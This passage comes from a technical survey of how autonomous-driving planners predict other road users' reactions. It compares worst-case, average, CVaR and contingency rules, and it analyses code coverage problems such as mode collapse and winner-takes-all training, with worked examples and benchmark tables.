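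*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's motion dataset, used the same kind of model to measure how much road users interact. It compared predictions for one road user with and without knowledge of another's future. The difference exceeded a threshold of 10 for 73% of pairs in the interactive part of the data and 48% in the standard part. This is a reasonable way to find scenes with interaction, but the difference is also large when the road user whose future was given was reacting to the other, so it cannot show how a driver would respond to a plan.

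### Can SPLT's world code carry the ego's plan?

During training, SPLT's world encoder takes in a window that includes the ego's later actions, so those actions can affect what each world code represents. When the planner runs, Villaflor and colleagues discard the encoder and test every ego code against every world code, so the ego's plan doesn't affect which world codes the planner tries.

One way the ego's later actions can leak into the world code is through the predicted return. During training, the world decoder predicts the return from the next step onwards, which depends on what the ego does later. The encoder sees those actions and the decoder does not, so passing them through the world code can lower the training loss. Suppose two training windows begin identically, but the ego later brakes in one and accelerates in the other. If the encoder gives them different world codes, one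 of those codes partly means "the ego will brake". When the search pairs that code with an ego code for accelerating, the decoder may predict the return of a braking car.

A second route is correlation between the cars' behaviour. Suppose that in the log, the other car slowed whenever the ego merged and kept its speed whenever the ego waited. The decoder receives both the ego's action and the world code, and either one is enough to predict the response perfectly, so training does not determine which one the decoder follows. At search time, the planner evaluates a combination that never appeared in the log, a merge paired with the code from the waiting windows. If the decoder follows the code, the other car keeps its speed and the rollout ends in a collision. If it follows the action, the other car slows under every world code, so taking the minimum over codes cannot reveal a possible crash.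 The divergence penalty slightly favours the second outcome because it applies to information carried by the code but not by the action. With SPLT's low β, that penalty is at most 0.007 for one binary digit.

This concern is inferred from SPLT's design and has not been measured. The closest test is on Trajectron++, where knowledge of the ego's plan reached the predictions by a different path. SPLT's success in the lead-car test does little to address the concern, because the lead car ignored the ego and the log included reckless controllers that followed the lead car closely. A direct test would change only the ego's later actions in a recorded window and check whether the world encoder assigns a different code. A stronger test would force merges in a simulator and compare the other agents' responses with those the codes predict.

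P2DBM has no such encoder and draws the other vehicles' codes from the current scene before the ego moves, so the ego's later steps cannot affect those codes. It can still overestimate how often other vehicles yield if the recorded drivers relied on signals missing from the data.

### Removing luck from the ego's side

The reverse problem, in which the ego's code or target carries information about the environment's luck, has known remedies. Paster, McIlraith and Ba, who proved when an agent can reliably reach a target return, also proposed a method called ESPER. It works in three stages:

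1. A network sorts recorded runs into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict the next state once the current state and action are known.
2. The program computes the average return for each cluster.
3. A policy learns to choose actions given that average, in place of the return the run happened to earn.

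In the five-state example, a cluster of "runs that reached s₁₁" would violate the rule in the first stage, because it reveals how the transition turned out. The permitted clusters are "took action 1", with an average return of 0, and "took action 2", with an average return of 5. The highest available return is now 5, and asking for it produces action 2.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) made the requirement explicit in *Dichotomy of Control*. Their policy depends on a latent variable z that summarises the future of a run, subject to two constraints:

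$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t)=0, \qquad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, s_t, a_t)=0$$

I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another, and h_t is the history. The constraints require that z give no more information about the reward or the next state once the state and action are known. z can therefore describe what the agent will do but not whether the agent will be lucky. At decision time, the agent samples several values of z, estimates the return of each, and acts on the best. If the constraints hold, the agent should earn the estimated return on average.

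Neither method predicts what a particular driver will do, so neither can replace a world model. But the same device could be applied in reverse to SPLT. Its world code should contain no information about the ego's later actions beyond what is already in the history, but its training objective has no term to enforce this.

### Planners that control only the ego

A planner can also get the right kind of prediction from the order in which its model generates movements. Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues (2019), in *PRECOG*, modelled each car's position S at step t as

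$$S^a_t=\mu^a(S_{1:t-1},\phi)+\sigma^a(S_{1:t-1},\phi)\,Z^a_t$$

where φ is the observed scene and Z is a random draw for car a at that step. Each position depends on where all the cars have been and on that car's own draw. To test a plan, the program sets the ego's draws and samples everyone else's as usual. Other cars can respond to what the ego has done, but they have no information about what it will do next.

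PRECOG searches for ego draws that lead to a goal, and the evaluation set that goal to the position the ego actually reached. With two cars, conditioning on this goal reduced the squared error for the other car from 0.478 to 0.426 square metres in CARLA and from 1.233 to 0.871 on nuScenes. With five cars on nuScenes, the error for the nearest car fell only from 2.369 to 2.324, much less than the standard error of about 0.19. The gains suggest that the model learned some interaction. However, the recorded ego may have reached its goal because others let it through, so the test does not cover goals the ego pursued against resistance. The planner also did not control any car.

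In *Contingencies from Observations*, Rhinehart and colleagues use the same type of model to control a simulated car. Their planner chooses only the ego's draws, and each draw sets how the ego reacts, so the same plan can turn if the other car yields and wait if it does not. They call a planner underconfident if it commits to one fixed path. The opposite error is to choose the other car's movements as well.

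Their planner matched the expert in most runs, but the version that used the same learned model and chose both cars' movements fell short in most of its left turns. A model that generates reactions in the right order is of little use if the search then picks whichever reactions favor its plan.

Newer traffic models make this approach easier to apply. *INTERACT* (2026) takes SMART, an existing model that generates traffic step by step, and conditions it on the ego's plan without retraining it or changing its architecture. SMART therefore keeps its prediction accuracy, which models trained jointly for prediction and planning often lose. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025), a learned driving policy controls every vehicle, and the user can change one vehicle's path and simulate the others again. In one example, one car advances farther, which lets another continue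 earlier. This is plausible, but the recording contains only one version of events, so nothing shows whether the second driver would have gone earlier.

### Building avoidance into the prediction

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Structured Reactive Planning*, condition on the ego's entire candidate path. Their model gives each vehicle a set of possible paths and assigns every combination a cost, with penalties for collisions and for driving too close. Low-cost combinations are more probable:

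$$p(Y\mid X)\propto e^{-C(Y,X)}$$

In an example with made-up costs, another car can keep its speed at a cost of 0 or slow down at a cost of 1. If the ego is not in the way, the car slows with probability e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹), or 27%. If the ego's path crosses in front of it and a collision adds 5 to the cost of keeping speed, the probability of slowing rises to 98%. The model predicts that other drivers will avoid the ego because a collision adds to their cost. It does not account for a driver who notices the ego too late.

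The planner picks the ego path with the lowest expected cost. The cost includes the other cars' costs, so a plan scores worse if it forces another car into an awkward manoeuvre. Liu and colleagues compared the planner with a version whose predictions ignored the ego's plan, and with their own implementation of PRECOG, on merges and turns in two simulators.

| Simulator and planner | Success | Collisions |
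|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reactive | 70% | 5.0% |
| CARLA, non-reactive | 46% | 5.0% |
| CARLA, PRECOG | 12% | 18.0% |
| Simba, reactive | 82% | 3.5% |
| Simba, non-reactive | 70% | 3.5% |
| Simba, PRECOG | 21% | 20.5% |

If Tang and colleagues are right, the reactive planner should be overconfident, but it collided no more often than the cautious one. The simulated traffic probably explains this. In Simba, the company's own simulator, the starting positions came from real recordings, but a hand-written car-following model with basic hazard detection then controlled the other cars. The CARLA cars also detected hazards and followed fixed routes. A planner that expects such cars to brake for it will usually be right. The CARLA test was also small, with only 100 scenarios and five collisions for each version.

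PRECOG's poor results show that getting the order of reactions right is not enough for good driving. Liu and colleagues point out that its planning objective does not guarantee collision avoidance and that its ego paths can collapse into too few distinct options.

### Training against traffic that responds

If recorded cars cannot respond to new ego behaviour, a learned model can replace them during training. Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained an ego model this way in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*. The model predicts several possible paths for the ego, follows one in simulation for two seconds, and then learns to return to the recorded path from its new position. During training, a separate decoder moves half of the surrounding vehicles in response to the ego, while the other half replay their recorded paths.

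When it replanned once per second, the ego vehicle collided in 2.00% of six-second runs on nuScenes, compared with 2.74% when the same model was trained only on recordings. At a busy intersection in the DeepScenario dataset, the collision rate fell from 10.13% to 2.08%. A comparison of three training set-ups shows that most of the nuScenes improvement came from practising recovery and only a little from the responsive traffic.

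| Other cars during training | Collisions, replanning every second | Collisions, replanning every half second |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths only | 2.24% | 3.08% |
| All responsive | 2.10% | 3.35% |
| Half of each | 2.00% | 3.10% |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Responsive traffic helped most in the first second, where it cut collisions by more than 23%, but made results worse between four and six seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their predicted drivers become passive over longer periods, while recorded drivers stay assertive. An ego vehicle trained against passive drivers would learn to expect others to yield more than they do.

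The responsive cars' behaviour may also depend on what the ego did in the recording. To keep the cars realistic, the program gives each one a goal, a position it reached in the recording at a random later time. If a driver braked to let the recorded ego merge, that goal lies farther back than it otherwise would, and the simulated car heads for it even when the simulated ego does not merge. The decoder also predicts a single future for the surrounding traffic, so the ego never practises the same moment against both a driver who yields and one who does not.

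For testing, Yadav and Meisen replayed the recorded paths of all other cars, to keep errors in the traffic model out of the ego's score. The collision rates therefore measure how well the ego avoids cars that ignore it, and are little evidence of whether it can negotiate a gap.

### Imagined replies in conversation

Other people's replies in a conversation raise the same problem, because they depend on beliefs and goals that the planner cannot see. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds a conversation planner from language models, with no further training. The planner keeps several weighted hypotheses about what the other participants know, want and feel. For each message it might send, it predicts the immediate effect, then the replies, then the situation after each reply. It uses these predictions to revise its message before sending it.

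The planner then uses the real reply to update the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a later deadline and thinks he is equally likely to be flexible or firm. If a flexible Bob would ask for her reasons with probability 0.6 and a firm Bob with probability 0.2, his asking raises the weight on "flexible" from 0.5 to 0.75. SPLT instead tests its world codes again at every step and does not weight them.

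SocialDreamer also lets each predicted reply depend only on information available to that participant, so Bob cannot react to a plan that Alice has not revealed. Sun and colleagues use this to argue that predictions learned from ordinary conversation remain valid when the ego plans. If two speakers send the same message in the same situation, their private reasons make no difference to the listener. The argument requires the model's state to include everything about the listener that influenced the choice of message. In the merging example, it would hold only if the state included which drivers had decided to make room.

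The test used 90 scenarios from SOTOPIA-Hard, a benchmark of conversations in which each participant has a private goal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash played the ego and GPT-6.1 Terra played its partner. GPT-6.2 Sol scored how fully the ego achieved its goal, from 0 to 10.

| Method | Goal score |
|---|---|
| SocialDreamer | 4.49 |
| Without the Bayesian update | 4.21 |
| Without the update or predicted replies | 3.93 |
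| Foresee and Act, which imagines one next state | 3.58 |
| Language model answering directly | 3.44 |

Predicting replies and learning from the real ones both appear to help, although the design cannot measure the value of predicted replies alone, because the Bayesian update depends on them. The gains did not extend to every kind of task. In bargaining, SocialDreamer closed 35 of 45 deals, against 17 for Foresee and Act, but it did so by conceding more, and it scored lowest of the three main methods on financial benefit. It also did worse than the other two when participants competed over an allocation.

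The partner in these conversations was also a language model, and a language model may predict another model's replies better than a person's. Sun and colleagues scored the outcomes of the conversations but did not compare the predicted replies with the actual ones.

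## Should the planner prepare for the worst predicted future or the average one?

Even if a planner predicts other drivers' reactions realistically, it still has to choose one action based on several possible futures. SocialDreamer weights its hypotheses by probability, P2DBM averages over sampled futures, and SPLT judges each action by its lowest predicted return. The choice of rule matters most when a rare response would have very bad consequences.

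Suppose the ego can merge in front of another car or wait. Merging earns 10 if the other car yields and −500 if it does not, and waiting earns 0. If p is the probability that the other car does not yield, the average return from merging is

$$10(1-p)-500p = 10-510p.$$

This is above 0 when p is below 10/510, or about 1.96%. Under the worst-case rule, merging is worth −500 whatever p is, so the ego waits even if only one driver in a million would refuse to yield.

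Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a common risk measure, gives results between the worst-case and average rules. It is the average over the worst share α of the futures. When p is no larger than α, the CVaR of merging is 10 − 510p/α. With α = 10%, the ego merges only if p is below 0.196%. Setting α to 100% gives the average rule, and shrinking it towards zero gives the worst case.

Contingency planning gives the planner new options without changing how it scores them. The planner chooses one first move to make in every case, then a separate continuation for each future. The ego car could move to the edge of its lane, watch the other car, and then merge or drop back. If this plan scores 8 when the other car yields and −2 when it does not, its average score is 8 − 10p, where p is the probability that the other car does not yield.

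| Option and rule | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at once, average | 9.49 | 4.90 | −15.50 |
| Merge at once, average of the worst 10% | 4.90 | −41.00 | −245.00 |
| Merge at once, worst case | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| Move to the edge, then decide, average | 7.99 | 7.90 | 7.50 |
| Merge at once, any rule, if the list lacks a refusal to yield | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Merging at once has the best average score only when p is below 0.4%, and moving to the edge has the best from there up to 80%. A worst-case planner would still wait, because waiting scores 0 and moving to the edge can score −2. If no listed future shows the other car refusing, every rule values merging at 10, so the ego merges even at p = 5%, where merging scores −15.5 on average. Contingency planning does not help then, because keeping the choice open has no benefit in any listed future.

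### What each rule needs from the model

The worst-case rule needs every listed future to be realistic, since one false collision can rule out a good plan. It does not need probabilities, so it suits SPLT, whose training treats all codes as equally likely. If SPLT averaged over its eight world codes, each would count for 12.5%. A single code predicting a collision would lower the value of merging to −53.75, and the ego would wait however rare refusals were. Averaging would make sense only if SPLT also learned how probable each code is in the current scene.

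Errors in the predicted returns also make the worst-case rule more cautious. Suppose merging is worth 10 in all eight futures, but each prediction is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The average of the eight predictions will usually be within about 3.5 of the true value, but the lowest will be about −4 on average. Waiting is probably easier to predict than merging, so its lowest predicted return will be closer to its true value, and the ego will often wait even though merging is safe.

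The average rule needs correct probabilities, especially for rare and costly futures. If 3% of drivers refuse to yield but the model predicts 1%, the ego merges and loses 5.3 on average. Data may not reveal the error, because a log of 100 merges has about a one in five chance of containing at most one refusal. CVaR is even more sensitive to such errors. With α = 10%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the predicted probability of refusal changes the value of merging by 5.1 under CVaR, compared with 0.51 under the average rule.

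Sampling adds another error. If one of eight sampled futures shows a refusal, the average is again −53.75, so the ego merges only if all eight are safe. At p = 5%, where merging is a mistake, all eight are safe 66% of the time, and the ego merges anyway. In this example, averaging fewer than 51 samples leads to the same choice as taking the worst one. P2DBM's merging tests used a milder collision penalty, so the two rules could lead to different choices there.

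Contingency planning requires the model to predict when the futures will start to look different. If the plan assumes the other driver's intention will be clear after one second but it takes three, the ego vehicle has to commit to one branch of the plan before that intention is clear. The shared first move must also be safe in every predicted future, because the vehicle makes it before it can distinguish them.

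### SPLT standing still

Li and colleagues' independent test of SPLT provides the clearest evidence that a worst-case planner can be too cautious. They trained SPLT alongside other methods and ran it in CARLA in one town from the training data and one new town. The infraction score starts at 100 and falls with each collision or traffic violation.

| | Imitation | SPLT | UNREST | Autopilot that produced the data |
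|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, route completed | 79.7% | 36.7% | 83.8% | 84.2% |
| Training town, infraction score | 54.5 | 73.9 | 70.2 | 82.8 |
| Training town, successful runs | 37.9% | 23.1% | 54.5% | 65.4% |
| New town, route completed | 77.1% | 48.2% | 90.0% | 95.8% |
| New town, infraction score | 47.0 | 70.7 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| New town, successful runs | 36.3% | 39.5% | 57.5% | 68.6% |

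SPLT had the best infraction score of all the learned planners in both towns, but it completed less than half of its routes on average. Li and colleagues blame its worst-case search for making the car stand still.

Part of SPLT's good infraction score comes from driving less of the route. If the score follows CARLA's rules, each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor. If infractions also occur evenly along the road, SPLT's 73.9 over 36.7% of the route corresponds to about 44 over a full route, and imitation's 54.5 over 79.7% corresponds to about 47. By this estimate, SPLT was no safer per kilometre than plain imitation in the training town, but it was safer in the new town, at about 49 against 38. These figures are rough because they treat averages over many routes as if they came from one.

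In SPLT's own paper, Villaflor and colleagues report very different results on the CARLA Leaderboard routes. SPLT completed 94.6% of the distance and imitation 95.3%, but SPLT had 1.9 collisions per kilometre and imitation 4.6. There, the worst-case rule seems to have made driving safer while barely reducing the distance completed. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | Villaflor and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
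|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 1.2 million steps from the autopilot of an existing driving project | 30 hours, or about 1.1 million steps, from CARLA's built-in autopilot |
| State | 14 numbers | 37 numbers |
| Randomness | Leaderboard traffic | Cars with random speeds and fields of view, and noise in the ego's controls |
| SPLT's settings | Chosen by its developers | Defaults from the developers' public code |

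The amount of data was similar, so it probably does not explain the difference. Li and colleagues deliberately made their traffic unpredictable by including some fast cars that saw only a short distance ahead, and the ego car could not tell which ones they were. A model trained on such traffic may well predict a collision under at least one of its world codes, and a single predicted collision is enough to count against a plan under SPLT's rule, which judges each plan by its worst predicted future.

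The reward may also have made stopping attractive. Li and colleagues awarded up to 1 point per step for driving at the right speed and subtracted 10 for a collision or traffic violation. In the training town, SPLT covered less than half the distance that imitation did but still earned 0.55 points per step, against 0.63 for imitation. When stopping loses so few points, a moderate predicted risk can be enough to make the planner stop.

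The test changed the traffic, the reward and the state together, so it cannot show how much of the standing still came from the worst-case rule. Running the same trained SPLT model with an average in place of the minimum would isolate the rule's effect. In the lead-car test, Villaflor and colleagues replaced the minimum with a maximum, which shows the danger of optimistic planning but doesn't measure the drawbacks of caution.

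The worst-case rule did little harm where randomness was less dangerous. When Li and colleagues tested simulated robots in three environments with added randomness, SPLT scored 88.6, 94.8 and 95.7, ahead of Trajectory Transformer at 83.7, 93.4 and 91.7.

### A driving score that does not add up

Li and colleagues' main measure, the driving score, gives SPLT 57.8 in the training town, third among the learned planners. That figure cannot be the official score. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the score on route i as

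$$D_i = R_i \times P_i$$

where R_i is the percentage of the route completed. P_i starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction, by a factor of 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The final score is the average over all routes. Since P_i never exceeds 1, the average score can't exceed the average completion, which was 36.7% for SPLT.

The same problem appears for SPLT in the new town, where its driving score is 56.4 and its completion is 48.2%, and for three altered versions of UNREST. Li and colleagues say they use the CARLA challenge metrics but give no formula. They describe the driving score as covering efficiency, safety and comfort, but the official formula has no comfort term. They may have used a different definition, or the numbers may contain an error. Under the official formula, SPLT could score at most 36.7 in the training town, so completion and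 infractions are a better guide to its performance there than the published driving score.

Even the official score can be higher for a planner that stops early. In a notice about changes from March 2025, CARLA reported that participants had learned to end a route early on purpose, because driving on risked further penalties. A car that has driven 60% of a route without an infraction scores 60 if it stops there. If it would hit two vehicles on the remaining 40%, finishing the route would score only 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36, because each collision multiplies the score by 0.6. CARLA replaced the multiplying penalties with a linear one to remove this incentive.

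### UNREST's way round the list

UNREST, the method Li and colleagues propose, is a version of Decision Transformer that limits optimism bias by using a target return only where the environment is predictable. It does not predict futures.

To find those stretches, Li and colleagues train two networks to predict the return still to come. One receives the history up to the ego's last action, and the other also receives the state that followed. If their predictions differ a lot, something outside the ego's control has just changed its expected return. The method measures the difference with KL divergence and marks a step as uncertain when the divergence exceeds 3. An uncertain stretch lasts at least 20 frames, or two seconds.

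In predictable stretches, the policy learns to reach a target that counts only the rewards up to the next uncertain step. In uncertain stretches, a placeholder replaces the target, and the policy learns to imitate the recorded driver. While driving, the program looks up the five most similar recorded states to decide which kind of stretch the ego vehicle is in.

UNREST completed more of its routes than imitation or SPLT in both towns. Removing the check for uncertainty during driving cut its completion in the training town from 83.8% to 52.6% and its infraction score from 70.2 to 65.2. Too much caution also hurt this method. When a hand-written rule identified uncertain states from features such as the distance to a traffic light, the infraction score rose to 72.6 but completion dropped to 43.8%.

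UNREST imitates the recorded drivers at uncertain moments, so at the merge it would accept about the same risk they did, whether or not that risk was sensible. A planner that searches can find a better action than the log usually shows, as P2DBM did when it pushed into gaps, but only if its predictions and its rule for using them are good enough.

### Average, risk measure and branching in the same tests

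*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* compares several of these rules on simulated navigation, reaching and pushing tasks. Its planner, Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP), averages the time to the goal over eight sampled futures and can branch after one or two blocks of actions.

One of its examples is a frozen patch on the way to a goal. Crossing the ice takes 10 blocks of actions, but half the time the agent falls through and loses the whole episode of 50 blocks. Crossing therefore takes 30 blocks on average and 50 in the worst case, so a safe detour of 20 is better by either measure. If the chance of falling were below 25%, crossing would be better on average, but the detour would still be better in the worst case.

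A planner that used the mean of eight sampled futures succeeded in 60.0% of episodes, averaged over nine tasks, and one that used CVaR succeeded in 58.1%. CVaR did slightly better on two tasks and worse on seven, with the largest gap, 8.5 points, on a task where the agent pushes a block near a pit. Most of the other gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. These tests give no reason to prefer CVaR.

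How the planner scored a failure mattered much more. CoLaP learns a time to the goal that can differ by direction, so falling through the ice takes one block and climbing out takes the maximum time on the scale. On four tasks with an irreversible failure, the planner succeeded in 88.9% of episodes with this score. A version that assumed equal times in both directions succeeded in 61.1% with the same eight futures. That version treated a fall as a short setback, and averaging could not correct the error.

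The paper also proves that branching can help only if the agent learns something useful before the irreversible outcome. To keep the planner from reacting to information it will not have, CoLaP groups futures whose predicted observations look alike at the branch point and gives each group a single continuation. In the four tasks with irreversible failures, which come without warning, branching raised success only from 88.9% to 91.4%.

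Branching helped much more when the agent could look first. In one task, one of two doors is locked at random, and a switch shows which. Guessing takes 10 blocks if right and 18 if wrong, an average of 14, while checking the switch and then walking to the open door takes 12. With perfect predictions, taken from the true simulator and the true time to the goal, branching raised success from 59.0% to 87.0%. The full method, which uses learned predictions, reached 71.0%.

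Failures are easier to find by sampling in these tests than in traffic. A typical hazard crossing fails half the time, so all eight samples miss the failure in only 0.4% of searches. If it failed 2% of the time, about the threshold in the merging example, all eight would miss it in 85% of searches. Sampling more futures did not help in these tests (success was 91.4% with 8 futures and 87.9% with 32), but the tests contained no rare failures for the extra samples to find.

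CoLaP's training data also made the failures easier to learn. Half of the training sequences came from moments when a random outcome could happen next, such as when an agent was at the edge of the ice. These moments were easy to find because the simulator logged the agent's position. A traffic log doesn't mark the moments when a driver might refuse to yield.

### When the score picks the wrong plan

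All of these rules depend on the planner's scores being right. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests this on two published world models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. The planners for these models score each sequence of actions by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal. They sample many sequences, keep the best-scoring ones, sample new ones around them, and repeat.

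Zhang and Li tested JEPA-WM in PointMaze, where the agent moves a ball through a U-shaped maze. They ran a small search of five rounds with 64 action sequences per round, then executed all 64 sequences from the last round in copies of the simulator. At least one sequence reached the goal in 90.3% of 144 episodes. The sequence with the best score reached it in 56.2%, and a randomly chosen one in 34.0%. Choosing by score was better than chance, but in about a third of all episodes it selected a sequence that failed when another would have worked.

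With a much larger search, the best-scored sequence succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a random sequence from the last round in 76.9%. By the last round, the search had concentrated on good sequences, and choosing by score no longer helped pick out the best of them.

The cause of the error differed between tasks. Zhang and Li replaced each predicted outcome with the one the action sequence actually produced, then scored it again. On PointMaze this removed most of the error, which therefore came from the predictions. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, it removed little. Better predictions alone would not have helped much there, because distance to the goal image was a poor way to score outcomes.

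With the small search, JEPA-WM succeeded in 61.8% of PointMaze episodes when it planned once and in 89.6% when it replanned after each block of actions. Someone who saw only the second figure would wrongly conclude that the score was a good way to choose plans.

The same could be true of the driving results. SPLT and P2DBM replan continually, so their success rates do not show whether they ranked the ego codes correctly at any one moment. These mazes and blocks also had no other agents, and each sequence of actions had only one outcome. In traffic, a planner needs a good score for every listed response. CARLA would allow a test like Zhang and Li's, which would start many copies of one merge, run each ego code against other cars that yield or refuse, and compare the returns with the model's predictions.

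## Why can a small set of codes miss behaviour that occurs in reality?

A planner can only compare its plans under the futures on its list. If none of those futures includes a driver who refuses to yield, the ego vehicle can merge and crash when a real driver closes the gap. Such a driver may be missing because the recordings contain very few of them, because training gave that behaviour no code, or because the planner didn't try the code that represents it. These causes need different fixes, but the crash alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

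### Behaviour that is rare in the log

Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, searched the nuScenes recordings for pairs of vehicles that must settle who goes first. They kept pairs that start on different paths and reach the same stretch of road within six seconds of each other, as in merging. Of 16,756 pairs, 351 (2.1%) qualified. If one in ten of those encounters included a refusal to give way, the dataset would contain about 35 refusals, spread across junctions of many shapes. The training loss is an average over all recordings, so 35 cases would barely affect it.

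The usual remedy is to train on rare cases more often, as CoLaP's training did with moments when a random outcome could follow. This distorts the predicted probabilities. If 1% of drivers refuse and training repeats each refusal ten times, refusals make up 10 of every 109 examples, and the model learns a probability of 9.2%. In the merging example, merging is better than waiting on average only when that probability is below 1.96%, so a planner that averages over outcomes would wait when it should go. Dividing the predicted odds by ten corrects the error.

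Repeating recorded examples cannot add a behaviour that nobody recorded. Villaflor and colleagues added reckless controllers for the lead-car test, which is easy in a simulator but unacceptable on a public road.

### A decoder that ignores its code

In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior's probabilities for every recording, so the code carries no information and the decoder makes the same prediction whichever code it receives. If SPLT's world model collapsed, its 32 rollouts would reduce to four different ones, one for each ego code. The planner would report no error, but its minimum over the eight world codes would be taken over eight copies of one averaged future.

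Collapse tends to begin early in training, when the encoder has learned nothing and the code is noise. The decoder can immediately predict better by ignoring the code. The encoder then gets no signal about how to improve, while the divergence term keeps pulling its output towards the prior.

With teacher forcing, the code's contribution stays small even at later steps, because the code helps mainly at the step where braking starts. Suppose the lead car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, each step lasts 0.2 seconds, and speeds in the log have a standard deviation of 3 metres per second. At that step the car is 1.2 metres per second slower than if it had driven on, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If the two futures are equally likely, this is enough for them to get separate codes when β is 0.01, where the threshold is 0.24 standard deviations, but far too little when β is 1, where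 the threshold is 2.35.

A model with discrete codes can still predict the same future for different codes. Hugenholtz and colleagues ran the released weights of Categorical Traffic Transformer, a predictor with explicit codes for which lane each car takes and which car passes first. All of its predicted futures were identical. The team also could not reproduce the published results, so the fault may lie in the released files. Comparing the predictions for different codes would expose this failure before anyone plans with the model.

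### What a uniform prior does to rare behaviour

To match SPLT's uniform prior exactly with eight codes, the encoder would have to assign an eighth of the logged data to each code. If 80% of recorded cars keep their speed and five other behaviours make up 4% each, keeping speed would take up 6.4 codes and the other five behaviours would share 1.6. SPLT's low β makes this pressure weak, but the prior still makes rare behaviour harder to separate.

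Suppose 5% of lead cars brake, and braking changes the predicted gap by d standard deviations. Predicting the average of the two futures adds 0.05 × 0.95 × d²/2, or about 0.024d², to the loss. If half the cars brake, it adds 0.125d². Under a uniform prior, using separate codes adds a penalty of β log 2, or about 0.69β, in both cases. With β = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 10 metres for the gap, separate codes reduce the loss once two equally common futures differ by 2.4 metres. If only 5% of cars brake, the futures have to differ by 5.4 metres. A prior that had learned the 5% frequency would reduce the average penalty to 0.20β and the required difference to 2.9 metres.

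A learned prior like L-MAP's also tells the planner how likely each code is in the current scene.

### Too few codes for the scene

If three vehicles can each go straight, yield or turn off, they have 3³ = 27 joint futures, and eight scene codes can represent at most eight of them.

Hugenholtz and colleagues built an oracle to measure how often a short list alone causes a predictor to miss feasible outcomes. The oracle is given the path every car will take but not its speed. It combines constant speed, acceleration and braking for the interacting cars, discards combinations that collide, and keeps a fixed number of the remaining joint futures, choosing those with the highest average speed. On six-second predictions, the oracle left out a feasible order of passing in 18.6% of time steps. AgentFormer, a learned predictor that outputs five joint futures, left one out in 69.8%. The short list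 therefore explains a minority of AgentFormer's omissions, though the test included only 41 pairs of vehicles.

SPLT's weak results on the medium-replay robot logs also suggest that it had too few codes. With 16 ego codes, it scored 75.0 with a hopping robot and 57.7 with a walking one, while Trajectory Transformer scored 91.5 and 82.6. Villaflor and colleagues note that these logs are the least like driving data, which they expect to contain a limited number of behaviours that stay consistent over time.

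Adding codes does not always help, since a fifth code made Multiple Futures Prediction worse on two of three datasets. Giving each vehicle three codes would cover all 27 futures but make the search larger.

### Winner-takes-all training and duplicated codes

*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that winner-takes-all training is close to K-means, a standard method for sorting points into K clusters. In both, each example belongs to the nearest prediction, and the best prediction is the mean of its examples. K-means reduces squared distance, so it splits a common, widely spread behaviour among several clusters before it gives a rare one its own cluster.

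Suppose 95% of oncoming cars go straight, and after a few seconds their positions are spread evenly over 20 metres of road. The other 5% turn off and end up 8 metres to the side, level with the middle of that stretch. The table compares the average squared error, in square metres, of two ways to use the codes.

| Number of codes | All codes on going straight | One code for turning off |
|---|---|---|
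| 2 | 11.9 | 31.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

With two or three codes, training does better when turning cars have no code of their own and share one with cars that go straight. With two codes, sharing shifts that code's prediction sideways by less than a metre. Turning off gets its own code only when there are four, although there are just two behaviours.

Evenly used codes are therefore weak evidence of coverage. *SimpliHuMoN* (2026), which predicts human body movement, reports that each of its six predictions was the closest in roughly a sixth of recordings, and presents this as a sign that they cover distinct outcomes. In the example with three codes, the codes are closest in 32%, 37% and 32% of recordings, yet none represents turning off.

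Splitting one behaviour across several codes also makes the probabilities misleading. If going straight has a probability of 60% and twelve codes share it equally, each gets 5% and ranks below a single code for a 10% behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested three predictors that each output 64 paths for a vehicle, and compared ways of reducing these to five. The table shows the final position error of the best of the five, in metres, on nuScenes.

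| Method | Wayformer | MTR-e2e | EMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most probable paths | 8.29 | 5.37 | 4.86 |
| Five most probable, skipping near-duplicates | 7.02 | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| Merging the 64 paths into five clusters | 3.05 | 2.85 | 2.53 |
| Training with only five codes | 2.98 | 2.94 | 2.45 |

Merging removes most of the error without retraining the model. However, a merged path is a weighted average, which can again fall between two real behaviours. On Waymo's data, merging cut Wayformer's error from 10.99 to 4.97 metres, but the share of scenes in which all five paths missed rose from 69.5% to 75.7%.

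Another remedy keeps the paths fixed and retrains only their probabilities. For each recording, it divides the credit among all codes according to how well each one explains the recorded path, as Multiple Futures Prediction does throughout training. Measured on the five most probable paths, Wayformer's error fell from 8.29 to 5.70 metres on nuScenes, but only from 10.99 to 10.37 metres on Waymo's data. Retraining the probabilities can move a neglected path into the top five, but it cannot add a path that the model doesn't already produce.

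P2DBM also uses winner-takes-all training, but overlap between codes is less of a problem when it draws codes for other vehicles, because twelve similar codes with a 5% probability each still make up 60% of the draws. Overlap is more of a problem for the ego vehicle, because if several of its eight codes are variants of waiting, the planner has fewer driving styles to compare.

### Teaching later predictions to differ

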